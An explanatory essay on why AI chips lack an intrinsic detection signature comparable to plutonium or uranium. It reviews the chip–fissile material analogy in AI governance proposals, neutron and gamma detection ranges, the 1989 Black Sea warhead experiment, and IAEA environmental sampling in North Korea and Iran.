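# Why AI chips have no natural signature like that of radioactive material

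## The comparison between AI chips and fissile material

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models. The most capable models need thousands of these chips working together, which has made the chips attractive to people who design international agreements on AI. Anyone can copy a trained model as quickly as they can send a file, but making an advanced chip requires a factory that costs billions of dollars. If governments ever agree to limit the training of powerful models, an organization will have to check that they comply, and chips look easier to check than code.

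Nuclear inspection is the usual model for checking compliance with international AI agreements. Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons that split more atoms. Weapons use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more than the natural share of uranium-235, one of uranium's isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check their nuclear material. Several AI proposals apply this arrangement to chips instead of plutonium and uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that inspectors had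 not found compliant. The NPT has a similar rule for nuclear material.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters of the comparison start with the physical similarities. An appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares computing power to uranium because both take a great deal of capital to produce, have a measurable quality, and can be used for harmless or harmful ends. Ordinary computer chips are everywhere, but *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes the hardware for advanced AI as scarce, expensive and hard to produce, much like enriched uranium. Small amounts of either plutonium or AI hardware are also of little concern. A bomb takes kilograms of plutonium, and the large training run that Scher and Thiergart (2024) use as an illustration in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* needs 100,000 H100s. The H100 is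 a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of accelerator) from the American company Nvidia.

Advanced AI chips also come from a small number of producers. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart estimate that AI chip production needs fewer than 20 fabrication plants, which makes the supply comparatively easy to monitor. On these grounds, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call computing power the component of AI most analogous to uranium in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025), though they also list ways in which the two differ.

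Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the comparison outright in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their main objection concerning chips is that AI has no input that its holders can reliably keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite tight export controls, and Kahn and Horowitz say the lead of a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States will not last. Better algorithms can also make up for missing hardware. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) grant that both technologies need finite physical inputs which few actors hold, but think the differences are larger. A state can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can check that it stays below that level, but no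 similar threshold separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the analogy between GPUs and nuclear weapons "stupid", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has made that sort of comparison about selling chips to China. Huang has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Nvidia would lose customers if the comparison guided policy.

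The two camps disagree about how concentrated the nuclear supply chain is. Kahn and Horowitz describe the raw materials of nuclear technology as geographically concentrated. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes uranium sources, processing equipment and nuclear facilities as relatively decentralised, and the chip supply chain as concentrated. TSMC's share of production supports Baker's view of chips for now. The critics' argument about time is stronger, since a rival can eventually learn to build a chip factory.

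### Where detection comes in

Nearly all of this concerns supply: who can make the chips, who can buy them, and how long the makers' lead will last. Even if the supporters are right about every factory, a government might have bought chips before an agreement began, or smuggled them in afterwards, and hidden them in a secret building. Counting factories cannot establish whether anyone could find them there, because that depends on physics and instruments.

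Arms controllers distinguish *declared* items, which a state has reported to the body that checks an agreement, from *undeclared* ones. Baker recounts that nuclear inspectors verify declared material largely by measuring it on site and watching the facilities. To find undeclared facilities, they depend on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and their own limited information. The older version of this system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although each weapons programme was exposed or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Finding undeclared items has therefore been the hard part of nuclear verification, and an AI agreement would face the same difficulty.

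The comparison between AI chips and fissile material is supposed to fail when it comes to detection. Baker, who is otherwise fairly hopeful about applying nuclear methods to AI, notes that centrifuges enriching uranium to weapons grade release unique particles that instruments can detect from some distance, and sees "no obvious analogues for AI". Scher and Thiergart judge AI chips "not particularly physically distinct" and think a nation-state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 of them. They therefore propose that inspectors track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) differs somewhat, at least on large sites, because thousands of advanced chips in one place form an industrial installation with the power, cooling and network connections that requires. Even so, he treats finding a clandestine cluster as a detection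 problem, separate from the problem of adding up a training run that its operators have spread over several firms or countries.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that inspectors at a nuclear site can measure how far a state has enriched its stored uranium, and so tell civilian fuel from weapons material. Inspectors in a data centre would find it much harder to tell permitted from forbidden use, because "computations do not leave physical traces". This remark is about what a chip has been used for. Whether chips have a signature in the sense that plutonium has one is a separate question, which concerns only whether a chip is present, what type it is and which individual chip it is.

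### Signatures and what they settle

A *signature* is a measurable physical trace that lets an observer infer that something is present, or what it is. These are different kinds of inference, and the example of a parked car helps distinguish them.

A trace can reveal an object's *presence*, its *kind*, or which *individual* it is, and a trace that settles one of these questions may be useless for the other two. Suppose a vehicle is parked behind a hedge at night with its engine running. A neighbour who hears a faint hum knows that a vehicle is there. If the sound is a diesel clatter and he knows engines, he may work out that it is a van, but he cannot tell from the noise whose van it is. The number plate would identify the individual vehicle. A plate lying in a ditch would still do so, but it would not show that the vehicle was nearby, and without access to the register the neighbour could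 not tell whether it came from a van or a saloon.

Different people need to know different things about chips. An analyst looking for a secret site would be satisfied just to detect that chips are there. A customs officer needs to know what kind of chips a crate holds, because a legal shipment of gaming cards and an illegal shipment of accelerators are both crates of electronics. An inspector who returns to a data centre after six months needs to identify individual chips, because otherwise the owner could show her the same thousand chips at two sites and have her count them twice.

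A car's engine noise is an *intrinsic signature*, which follows from what the object is, whether or not the maker wanted it. Its number plate is an *engineered signature*, which exists only because someone designed or attached it. Plutonium's radiation is intrinsic, and more firmly so than engine noise, because a car maker can fit a better silencer but no one can alter plutonium so that it stops decaying. (Lead or water around it can still reduce the radiation that reaches a detector.) A serial number etched on a chip is engineered. So is a secret key stored in the chip's circuits, which the chip can use to prove its identity to a distant computer. *Keep the Future Human* counts it as an advantage of chips over uranium that manufacturers can build security mechanisms into them. But an engineered signature depends on whoever put it there, and on nobody having removed it or moved it to something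 else.

Observers can also use different methods. In *passive detection*, they record what an object emits by itself, as the neighbour does when he listens. In *active detection*, they send something at the object, such as X-rays, neutrons, radio waves or a digital query, and record the response. The car's owner does this when she presses her remote key and sees the lights flash, which works even when the engine is off and the neighbour can hear nothing. The distinction between passive and active detection is separate from the one between intrinsic and engineered signatures. X-raying the car and pressing the key are both active, but the X-ray image shows metal that any car of that model contains, while the lights flash only because the maker fitted a receiver.

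The last factor is *background*, the signal that a detector records when the object is absent. An engine that is easy to hear on a country lane is inaudible beside a motorway. Radiation detectors have a similar problem, because rocks, building materials and the sky all supply some radiation. Suppose a counter in an empty room registers 100 particles a minute on average. Random arrival alone will move the count by about ten either way (the square root of 100), so a reading of 105 is within normal variation, while a reading of 200 means that something is there. No object therefore has a fixed detection range. The range depends on how strongly the object emits, what stands in between, the size of the detector, how long it measures, and the level of background. For a chip, the background consists mostly of other electronics. AI was a small part of even the data-centre industry not long ago. In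 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to other work.

### What an AI accelerator is made of

An inspector would be looking for the die, the thin rectangle of silicon that does an accelerator's computing. It carries tens of billions of transistors and, in the largest designs, measures between two and three centimetres on a side. Some accelerators join two such dies and run them as one.

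Several stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor die. Each stack consists of thin memory dies connected by vertical wires that run through them. The memory is millimetres from the processor because running an AI model means constantly fetching enormous tables of numbers, and a longer path would leave the processor idle. The processor and memory share a base full of fine wiring. Together with the base, the outer contacts and often a metal lid, they form the package, which is what people usually mean by an AI chip. The package fits in the palm of a hand.

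Everything outside the package supports the chip. The manufacturer mounts the package on a circuit board with components that regulate its power supply. A server holds several of these boards, often eight, along with ordinary processors, network cards and a cooling system. Servers slide into a rack, a steel cabinet around two metres tall, and the densest recent racks hold 72 accelerators or more. A data centre contains rows of racks.

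These layers matter because a trace may come from one of them and reveal little about the others. For example, Scher and Thiergart point out that some of the newest AI chips require liquid cooling, which might make them detectable, but that H100s exist in air-cooled versions and that a state could fairly easily disguise the difference. Pipes and pumps belong to the server and the building, so an owner can take an accelerator out of a server and drive it away in a padded box without them.

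Another difficulty is that regulators decide what counts as an "AI chip", whereas plutonium-239 is the same substance whatever its owner calls it. The American export controls, whose criteria Scher and Thiergart adopt for convenience, classify chips by total performance, performance density and whether the seller markets the product for data centres. Officials have already revised these criteria once. An instrument might conceivably tell one model of chip from another, but none can measure how a company advertises it. To establish that an object is a regulated chip, an inspector would first have to recognise the model and then look it up.

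### Two claims to test

The popular comparison between AI chips and fissile material rests on two factual claims. The first is that instruments can find and identify fissile material from a distance by its radiation. The equipment used in nuclear safeguards is one reason to examine this claim closely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, reports that safeguards worldwide use over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, but only 400 radiation and other sensors. If radiation revealed nuclear material at any useful distance, one would expect sensors to make up a larger share. But cameras and seals also show that material already measured has stayed where it was, so these counts alone don't disprove the claim. The claim also needs to specify a distance, because a detector that works at arm's length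 would support a very different treaty from one that works from across a border.

The other claim is that a chip emits nothing that could identify it from a distance. Taken literally, "emits nothing" is false for any chip that is switched on, because a working processor turns the current it draws into heat. It is still an open question whether the heat, or any other trace, distinguishes an accelerator from other electronics, at what range, and whether anything measurable remains when the power is off.

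## How far away plutonium and uranium can be detected

Every isotope of plutonium and uranium is radioactive, which means its nuclei are unstable and eventually decay, emitting particles. Alpha particles (helium nuclei) and beta particles (electrons) stop within a thin layer of material, so hardly any leave a weapon. Detecting a weapon from several metres away therefore requires measuring neutrons or gamma rays, which are high-energy photons. Neutrons and gamma rays come from different processes and support different conclusions about what material is present.

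### Where the radiation comes from

Most of the neutrons come from spontaneous fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits in two without being struck and releases about two neutrons. Isotopes with even numbers of both protons and neutrons do this most often. Every plutonium nucleus has 94 protons. Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon-makers want, has 145 neutrons in each nucleus, and a kilogram of it releases only 22 neutrons a second by spontaneous fission. Plutonium-240 has 146, and a kilogram of it releases 910,000 neutrons a second.

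Reactors that make plutonium-239 also make some plutonium-240, which makes up about 6 per cent of ordinary weapon-grade plutonium. The plutonium-240 emits about 55,000 neutrons per second in each kilogram of the mixture, nearly all of the 56,000 total that Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) give in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*. Most of the rest come from alpha particles that knock neutrons out of light elements such as oxygen.

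Weapon-grade uranium releases only 1.6 neutrons per second per kilogram, about 35,000 times fewer than plutonium. The exact figures depend on the mix of isotopes. The Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2010) gives about 3 for highly enriched uranium and 60,000 for plutonium, a ratio of about 20,000.

Gamma rays mostly follow alpha or beta decay, which often leaves the new nucleus with extra energy that it releases as a photon. A nucleus can only have certain energies, which depend on its structure, and the photon's energy equals the gap between two of them. Each isotope therefore has its own set of gamma energies, or lines. Uranium-235 has a strong line at 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and plutonium-239 has one at 414 keV. A decay product of uranium-238 emits at 1,001 keV. High-purity germanium detectors can measure these energies to within about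 2 keV, which is usually enough to identify the isotope.

Lines from different isotopes sometimes coincide. Uranium-235 emits at 186 keV, but so does radium-226, which is present in soil and building materials everywhere. In *Simulating the Passive Neutron and Gamma Signatures of Containerized Nuclear Warheads*, Sonder, Prünte and colleagues (2023) suggest looking for a weaker uranium-235 line at 205 keV instead.

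Neutrons have no such lines. When Sonder and colleagues replaced the plutonium in a simulated warhead with less than a millionth of a gram of californium-252, a strong neutron emitter, the neutrons outside the container looked almost the same. A neutron count can therefore show that a neutron source is present, but identifying the material requires gamma rays. An inspector can't use either kind of radiation to identify an individual warhead, because two warheads of the same design and age would give off much the same radiation, so she still needs a tag or a seal.

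### Calculating the range

To estimate detection distances, Fetter and colleagues devised four model warheads. Each has a core of either 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium or 4 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The core sits inside a tamper, a heavy metal shell that briefly holds the core together as it explodes. The tamper is either tungsten or depleted uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. Each model also includes explosive and an aluminium case.

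Suppose a warhead emits *S* neutrons per second, equally in all directions. At a distance *r* they have spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*r*², so each square metre receives *S*/4π*r*² of them per second. Multiplying this by the detector's area and by its efficiency (the fraction of arriving neutrons that it registers) gives the signal. Background neutrons also arrive, at a rate of *b* per square metre per second, and the detector registers some of those too. The signal equals the background at the distance

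*r* = √(*aS* / 4π*b*)

where *a* is the detector's area times efficiency for the signal, divided by the same product for the background. Fetter and colleagues assume enough shielding around the detector, on the sides facing away from the warhead, to make *a* equal to 1. The size of the detector then drops out, because a larger one collects more signal and more background in the same proportion.

At sea level, *b* is about 50. Each plutonium model emits about 400,000 neutrons per second from its surface, including those produced by extra fissions inside. Dividing 400,000 by 4π × 50 gives 637, and the square root of that gives a distance of about 25 metres. The uranium model with a tungsten tamper emits 30 neutrons per second, and the same calculation gives 0.2 metres. Because that distance is measured from the centre of the weapon, it falls inside the weapon, and the signal is below the background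 even at the surface.

A signal can be weaker than the background and still be detectable if the observer knows the background well and counts for long enough. The signal accumulates in proportion to the counting time *t*, while random fluctuations in the background grow only with its square root. Fetter and colleagues require the signal to exceed five standard deviations of those fluctuations, which leaves less than three chances in ten million of a false alarm from chance alone. For a detector of area *A* and efficiency *E*, the range becomes

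*r* = [*AE* / 400π²*b*]^¼ × *S*^½ × *t*^¼

A hand-held neutron detector weighs about 10 kilograms, has an area of 0.02 square metres and registers 5 per cent of the neutrons that reach it. In one minute it could detect a plutonium model at about 15 metres, and a transportable detector of about 100 kilograms could do so at nearly 40 metres. In the table below, the lower figure in each range is for the hand-held detector and the higher is for the transportable one.

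| Core and tamper | Neutrons per second at the surface | Neutron range in one minute | Gamma range in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, tungsten | 30 | 0.1–0.3 m | 0.1–0.2 m |
| Uranium, depleted uranium | 1,400 | 0.9–2 m | 8–15 m |
| Plutonium, tungsten | 400,000 | 15–40 m | 0.4–2 m |
| Plutonium, depleted uranium | 400,000 | 15–40 m | 6–10 m |

Counting for an hour instead of a minute would extend the neutron range for plutonium to between 40 and 110 metres, which is less than three times the one-minute range.

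The second row of the table is a little misleading about uranium. A detector can pick up that weapon at 8 to 15 metres mainly because its tamper holds 79 kilograms of depleted uranium, which emits 1,001 keV gamma rays that are energetic enough to escape. The 12 kilograms of fissile uranium in the middle contribute little. Plutonium weapons are also detectable at long range mostly because of a non-fissile isotope, plutonium-240, which emits most of their neutrons and which weapon makers would prefer to avoid.

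Fetter and colleagues consider their ranges theoretical maximums for these models and detectors, because in practice the background is often uneven or poorly known. Near a nuclear reactor, the neutron background can be 100 times higher, which would cut the 25-metre distance for plutonium to 2.5 metres. They are fairly confident about neutrons from plutonium warheads, but gamma rays depend much more on the design. For example, a weapon with a thin outer case of depleted uranium could be detected from about three times as far as one with a tamper of the same metal. They chose the uranium and tungsten model as a worst case. They doubt that either superpower had a weapon so hard to detect, but accept that someone could probably design one.

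### The Black Sea experiment

In the late 1980s, Soviet scientists disagreed about these ranges by a factor of more than ten. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the director of a Soviet geochemistry institute had claimed that radiation detectors could find nuclear warheads kilometres away. Roald Sagdeev, who led the Soviet space research institute and was one of Fetter's co-authors, wanted to show that this was wrong. The range equation suggests he was right. For its signal to equal the background at one kilometre, a source would have to emit over 600 million neutrons per second, as many as about 1,600 of the plutonium models combined. In practice it would have to be even stronger, because the equation ignores absorption by air, which absorbs a fission neutron after about 250 metres on average.

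On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet scientists tested their instruments on a real warhead. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group where Cochran worked, organized the experiment with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Soviet Navy provided the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta, with a single nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launch tubes. A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce a ten-minute limit on recording, but they stretched it to about 24 minutes by adding time for set-up and calibration.

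The American team placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the warhead. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts per second there, compared with 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The spectrum contained clear lines from uranium-235 and plutonium-239. It also contained traces of uranium-232, which forms only in reactors and was therefore a clue to the uranium's origin.

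Some of these results surprised the Americans, who had based their expectations on the simplified models. The detector picked up low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235, even though about a millimetre of lead is enough to stop most of them, as Fetter and von Hippel (1990) explain in *The Black Sea Experiment*. There was evidently almost no heavy metal between the uranium and the detector. The models therefore predicted the scale of the detection ranges well, but were less accurate about what any particular warhead would look like to a detector.

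From these measurements, Fetter and colleagues estimated that their detector could have identified either isotope from about 4 metres above the warhead, with ten minutes of counting and a threshold of three standard deviations. The range to the side of the tube was 1.5 metres for uranium-235 and 3 metres for plutonium-239. In front, where the lid provided less shielding, it was 6 metres for uranium-235 and 12 metres for plutonium-239. Two decades later, Cochran was more cautious and wrote that the detector had to be within a metre or so of an unshielded warhead.

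A cruder method is to ignore the energies and look for a rise in the total count. With a uniform background, this would have worked at 13 to 20 metres. But the background above the ship seemed to vary by a factor of two over 30 metres, because steel contains small amounts of natural radioactive elements and some parts of the ship have more steel than others. Fetter and colleagues concluded that the practical range was only 2 to 5 metres, and that neither a bigger detector nor a longer count would improve it. Longer counting averages out the random fluctuations that set the limit in the equation, but it doesn't remove the bias caused by an uneven background.

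Neutrons could be detected from further away. Two Soviet helicopters flew slowly past the ship, each carrying neutron counters with a total area of 2.5 square metres. Their operators divided the ship's length into ten zones and compared the count in each with a threshold of three standard deviations above the background. According to Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, the pass at about 30 metres gave 6.87 counts per second above background in the zone with the loaded launcher. The threshold was 2.49, so the launcher was clearly detected, in about ten seconds.

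The second helicopter passed at nearly 80 metres and recorded 2.92 counts per second above background in the same zone, just over the threshold of 2.73. This was the right zone, and no other exceeded the threshold. By the inverse-square law, a signal of 6.87 at 30 metres should have fallen to about 1.1 at 76 metres, which agrees with the figure of about one neutron per second that Fetter and von Hippel give for that distance. Chance or an uneven background probably helped to raise the reading above the threshold. Belyaev and colleagues say they designed the system to detect a single warhead at up to 100 or 150 metres, where the warhead's neutrons amount to at most a tenth of the background. They also report that the system had found nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979. Outsiders could not check this because the US Navy's policy was neither to confirm nor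 to deny the presence of nuclear weapons.

Two of the seven experiments that day failed. One Soviet team drove a truck with a large sodium iodide gamma detector onto a transport ship and sailed it past the *Slava*. The Americans concluded from the data that the instrument had detected the cruiser's steel and missed the warhead. Operators of another gamma detector, which stayed on shore, said it had located the warhead from 40 feet (12 metres) a few days earlier, when the ship was in port, but at Yalta the ship was too far out.

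The conditions also favoured detection. Fetter and von Hippel note that the launcher was above the deck and unshielded. The ship had no nuclear reactor, and everyone knew which tube held the missile.

### Hiding a warhead, and the active reply

The American and Soviet scientists agreed afterwards that a warhead would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect passively if it was shielded, stored near a reactor, or contained no plutonium-240 or uranium-232. Fetter and colleagues had reached a similar view in their calculations, and state that "passive detection can probably be evaded".

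The simplest way to hide a warhead from detectors is to shield it. Hiding one of the plutonium models from a hand-held detector at one metre for one minute would take several hundred kilograms of neutron-absorbing material, and blocking the gamma rays from a depleted-uranium tamper would take a comparable or greater weight of heavy metal. A missile could hardly carry that much, but a shielded room or storage box has no such weight limit, and a cheat could move warheads into one during an inspection. A cheat could also remove nearly all the plutonium-240 from the plutonium, which Fetter and colleagues thought feasible at a cost of one to several million dollars per warhead. This would largely remove the material's intrinsic signature, though the gamma lines of plutonium-239 would remain.

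Inspectors can also use active detection. In radiography, they send X-rays or gamma rays through an object and record what comes out the other side, as a hospital does with a broken arm. Uranium and plutonium are extremely dense and cast a dark shadow. Heavy-metal shielding does too, so using lead to hide the material's gamma rays makes the suspicious shadow larger. However, tungsten absorbs gamma rays nearly as well as uranium does, so the image shows that something dense is present but not what it is. The method also has almost no range, because the object has to fit between the source and the detectors. Submarine missiles would have to be taken out of their launch tubes.

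Neutron interrogation is more conclusive. Inspectors fire neutrons at the object, and if it contains fissile material, some of the nuclei split and release new neutrons. Detecting these can prove that fissile material is there, provided the detector can distinguish them from the neutrons in the beam. One way is to send a short pulse and wait for its fast neutrons to leave. The slower ones that remain can still cause fissions, and any fast neutron detected after the wait came from one.

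Distance limits active detection much more than passive detection. The outgoing neutrons spread out on the way to the warhead and the returning ones on the way back, so the signal falls with the fourth power of distance. Doubling the distance cuts the signal to a sixteenth. Fetter and colleagues calculated ranges of 3 to 6 metres for a one-second measurement with a pulsed source, and 10 to 16 metres for an hour-long one. For plutonium, this was no better than detecting the neutrons it already emits. The method is useful mainly for uranium weapons with a tungsten tamper, which are almost undetectable otherwise. Stronger sources would reach further, but they would need large power supplies and endanger people nearby.

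### What newer instruments have changed

Detectors have improved since 1990, but better detectors can extend the range only a little. They don't change the emission rate or the natural background, and in the equation the range grows only with the fourth root of the detector's area times its efficiency. The transportable neutron detector in the 1990 calculation registers 14 per cent of the neutrons that reach it. A detector of the same size that registered all of them would have a range only about 60 per cent longer. Doubling the range at the same efficiency would take a detector sixteen times larger.

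Newer simulations have mostly changed what inspectors can expect to learn at close range. Sonder and colleagues modelled containerized warheads and found that commercial detectors would easily pick up the neutrons from plutonium at one metre. Gamma rays were less dependable. In one of the two designs, a uranium shell called a tamper reduced the plutonium's gamma signal by a factor of more than a million, so an inspector relying on gamma rays alone could be unable to confirm that plutonium was present. The results for the other design, which had no uranium tamper, agree well with the Black Sea measurements.

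In the same simulations, Sonder and colleagues put 50 grams of plutonium in a drum of scrap metal and surrounded it with shielding. The shielding absorbed most of the radiation but emitted faint gamma rays of its own as it captured neutrons. These could reveal the plutonium, but detecting them would take hours of measurement. The researchers recommend limiting the size of the drums, to leave less room for shielding, and weighing them.

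Highly enriched uranium is still hard to confirm with passive methods, according to *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026), because the metal absorbs most of its own low-energy gamma rays and emits so few neutrons. The system described in the paper instead sends a beam of neutrons through the sample and times their arrival on the other side, which gives the energy of each neutron. Different isotopes absorb neutrons at different energies, so the energies missing from the transmitted beam show which isotopes are present. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) used this technique to tell plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium, while restricting what the inspectors could learn about the object. The technique is a good test of whether an item is what its owner declares, but it requires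 the owner to put the item in the beam.

Attempts to detect fissile material from far away have made less progress than close-range methods. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service described an American project that aimed to detect it up to a kilometre away by firing high-energy photons at it. Other systems at the time worked only at very close range. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026) reports that radiography and a related X-ray method are widely used for cargo and vehicles, and that neutron interrogation is routinely used to measure nuclear waste. More capable active systems for screening cargo or working at a distance have not got beyond demonstrations.

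Recent work on satellites, which orbit where there is no air, does describe detection ranges of kilometres. Danagoulian (2025), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*, calculates that a small inspection satellite could detect a thermonuclear weapon in orbit from 4 kilometres away in about a week. The inspector would not need its own beam, because protons in the Earth's inner radiation belt would strike the weapon's uranium case and knock out an average of about 4 million neutrons per second, ten times what the plutonium models emit on the ground. The inspector would expect to record only five neutrons in that week, but this would be enough because the detector could reject nearly everything coming from other directions. Huber proposes a narrow photon beam, which in a vacuum can travel a few kilometres without spreading wider than the target, so it avoids the loss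 on the way out. Both are design studies, and neither method would help detect a weapon in a basement.

Instruments can therefore find and identify fissile material from metres away, and can detect unshielded plutonium from tens of metres if a neutron count is enough. At close range the identification can be very good. A few gamma lines measured on the *Slava* established that the tube held uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which no photograph could have done, but the inspectors had to be on the ship to measure them. A passive detector might miss a well-designed uranium weapon even when held against its case, and an analyst could not search a country for hidden plutonium by its radiation. This helps explain why nuclear safeguards use so many more seals than radiation sensors.

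## What isotopes and stray particles reveal about nuclear work

Radiation detectors reach only a few metres, but inspectors who can get inside a building can also learn about nuclear material from dust, even after the material has gone. They wipe up the dust and send it to a laboratory, which measures the isotopes in it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes the radioactivity of the uranium particles in such a sample as undetectable, so the laboratory sorts the atoms by mass instead of waiting for them to decay.

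### Enrichment, reactor history and age

Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so dissolving or purifying uranium hardly changes its mix of isotopes. Only an enrichment plant or a reactor changes the mix noticeably. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Uranium with 4 per cent has been through an enrichment plant, and so has uranium with 0.2 per cent, because enriching one part of a batch depletes the rest.

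The proportions of isotopes sometimes indicate the enrichment method. In Iraq in 1991, inspectors found uranium so depleted that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). No country was known to be still using that technique.

Reactors also produce isotopes, such as uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990) explain in *Fissile Materials and Weapon Design* that enriched uranium contains uranium-236 only if the plant's raw material included uranium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so nearly all of it comes from reactors, and its share of plutonium-240 grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

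Isotopes can also date plutonium. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Americium is a different element, so chemists remove it when they purify plutonium, and it then starts to build up again from zero. After *t* years, a fraction e^(−λ*t*) of the plutonium-241 remains, where λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life, or 0.0485 per year. The rest has become americium. If *R* is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, then

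*R* = e^(λ*t*) − 1, so *t* = ln(1 + *R*) / λ

Fetter and colleagues assume that fresh weapon-grade plutonium contains 0.44 per cent plutonium-241, or 4.4 grams per kilogram. Ten years later, about 2.7 grams would remain and 1.7 grams would have turned into americium. A laboratory that measured these amounts would get a ratio of 0.63. The logarithm of 1.63 is 0.49, and dividing that by 0.0485 gives about ten years. The laboratory doesn't need to know the original 4.4 grams, because it measures both what has decayed and what is left. (The americium decays too, but so slowly that ignoring this changes the answer by less than 1 per cent.)

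The method dates the plutonium's last purification, which may be later than its first separation from reactor fuel. For example, Iran had declared some plutonium solutions to be 12 to 16 years old, but a 2005 report in the IAEA's series *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* records that they appeared younger. Iran replied that it had purified the contents of one bottle in 1995 and the other in 1998. Either those purifications or an undeclared separation in those years would explain the result.

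### From a cotton cloth to a declaration

The IAEA's inspectors began taking such samples in Iraq. They could not collect conventional samples from a bombed nuclear site, so they wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* recounts that the towels picked up uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. In 1996 the agency made environmental sampling a regular inspection measure.

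An inspector now opens a sealed kit, puts on gloves and wipes surfaces with cotton squares 10 centimetres on a side. The IAEA packs the kits in a clean room, since a speck from an earlier inspection could incriminate the wrong country. Its laboratory near Vienna screens the samples and replaces the country's name with a code. It then shares the work of analysing them with partner laboratories, and adds its own control samples to check their work.

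For particle analysis, technicians transfer particles from the cloth to a small disc. In secondary ion mass spectrometry, a beam of ions strikes the disc and knocks out more ions, which the instrument separates by mass. The instrument produces one image for uranium-235 and another for uranium-238, with a bright spot wherever there is a particle. Comparing the two images gives the enrichment of each particle. In 2002, a single automated run could cover several thousand particles.

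The other method, bulk analysis, dissolves the whole sample and gives an average. It is more sensitive, but an average can hide the most important particles. If a cloth holds 99 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size enriched to 90 per cent, the average enrichment is 1.6 per cent, which looks like weakly enriched uranium of no military interest. Particle analysis would show the one particle of weapon-grade material.

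Analysts then compare the results with what the state has declared. A plant that enriches uranium to 5 per cent should not have particles enriched to 60 per cent on its floor. If it does, the laboratory checks its measurements and may analyse stored samples, or inspectors may return to collect more. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* reports a detection limit below a trillionth of a gram and some 15,000 samples from 84 countries by 2021.

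Even with this sensitivity, inspectors still need to get inside. They can take soil, water or plants from outside a site, but traces there may be heavily diluted, so the IAEA concentrates on surfaces inside buildings. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026) also notes that analysis with the instruments in current use is slow and expensive.

### North Korea's plutonium

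North Korea sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material on 4 May 1992. It declared about 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it from reactor fuel in one campaign in 1990. The IAEA later reported that inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste at the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly completed separation plant.

Separation divides dissolved fuel into plutonium and waste, and a little plutonium always stays in the waste. The IAEA could therefore test the claim that North Korea had run only one separation campaign. If the claim were true, the isotopes in the plutonium and the waste should have matched. The IAEA found that the declared plutonium and waste did not fit its results, which suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared.

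The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated, because isotopic ratios are the same in a gram as in a kilogram. Working out the total required records and access to other sites. North Korea did not provide enough of either, and a decade later the IAEA still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was correct and complete.

### Iran's enriched particles

In February 2003 Iran acknowledged that it was building two plants at Natanz to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its isotopes. Inspectors took samples at the smaller plant from March, before Iran had put any uranium into it. On 11 June the IAEA gave Iran the results, which included particles of highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Iran had declared no such material and said it had not enriched any uranium. According to the IAEA's August report, Iran attributed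 the particles to centrifuge parts that it had bought abroad.

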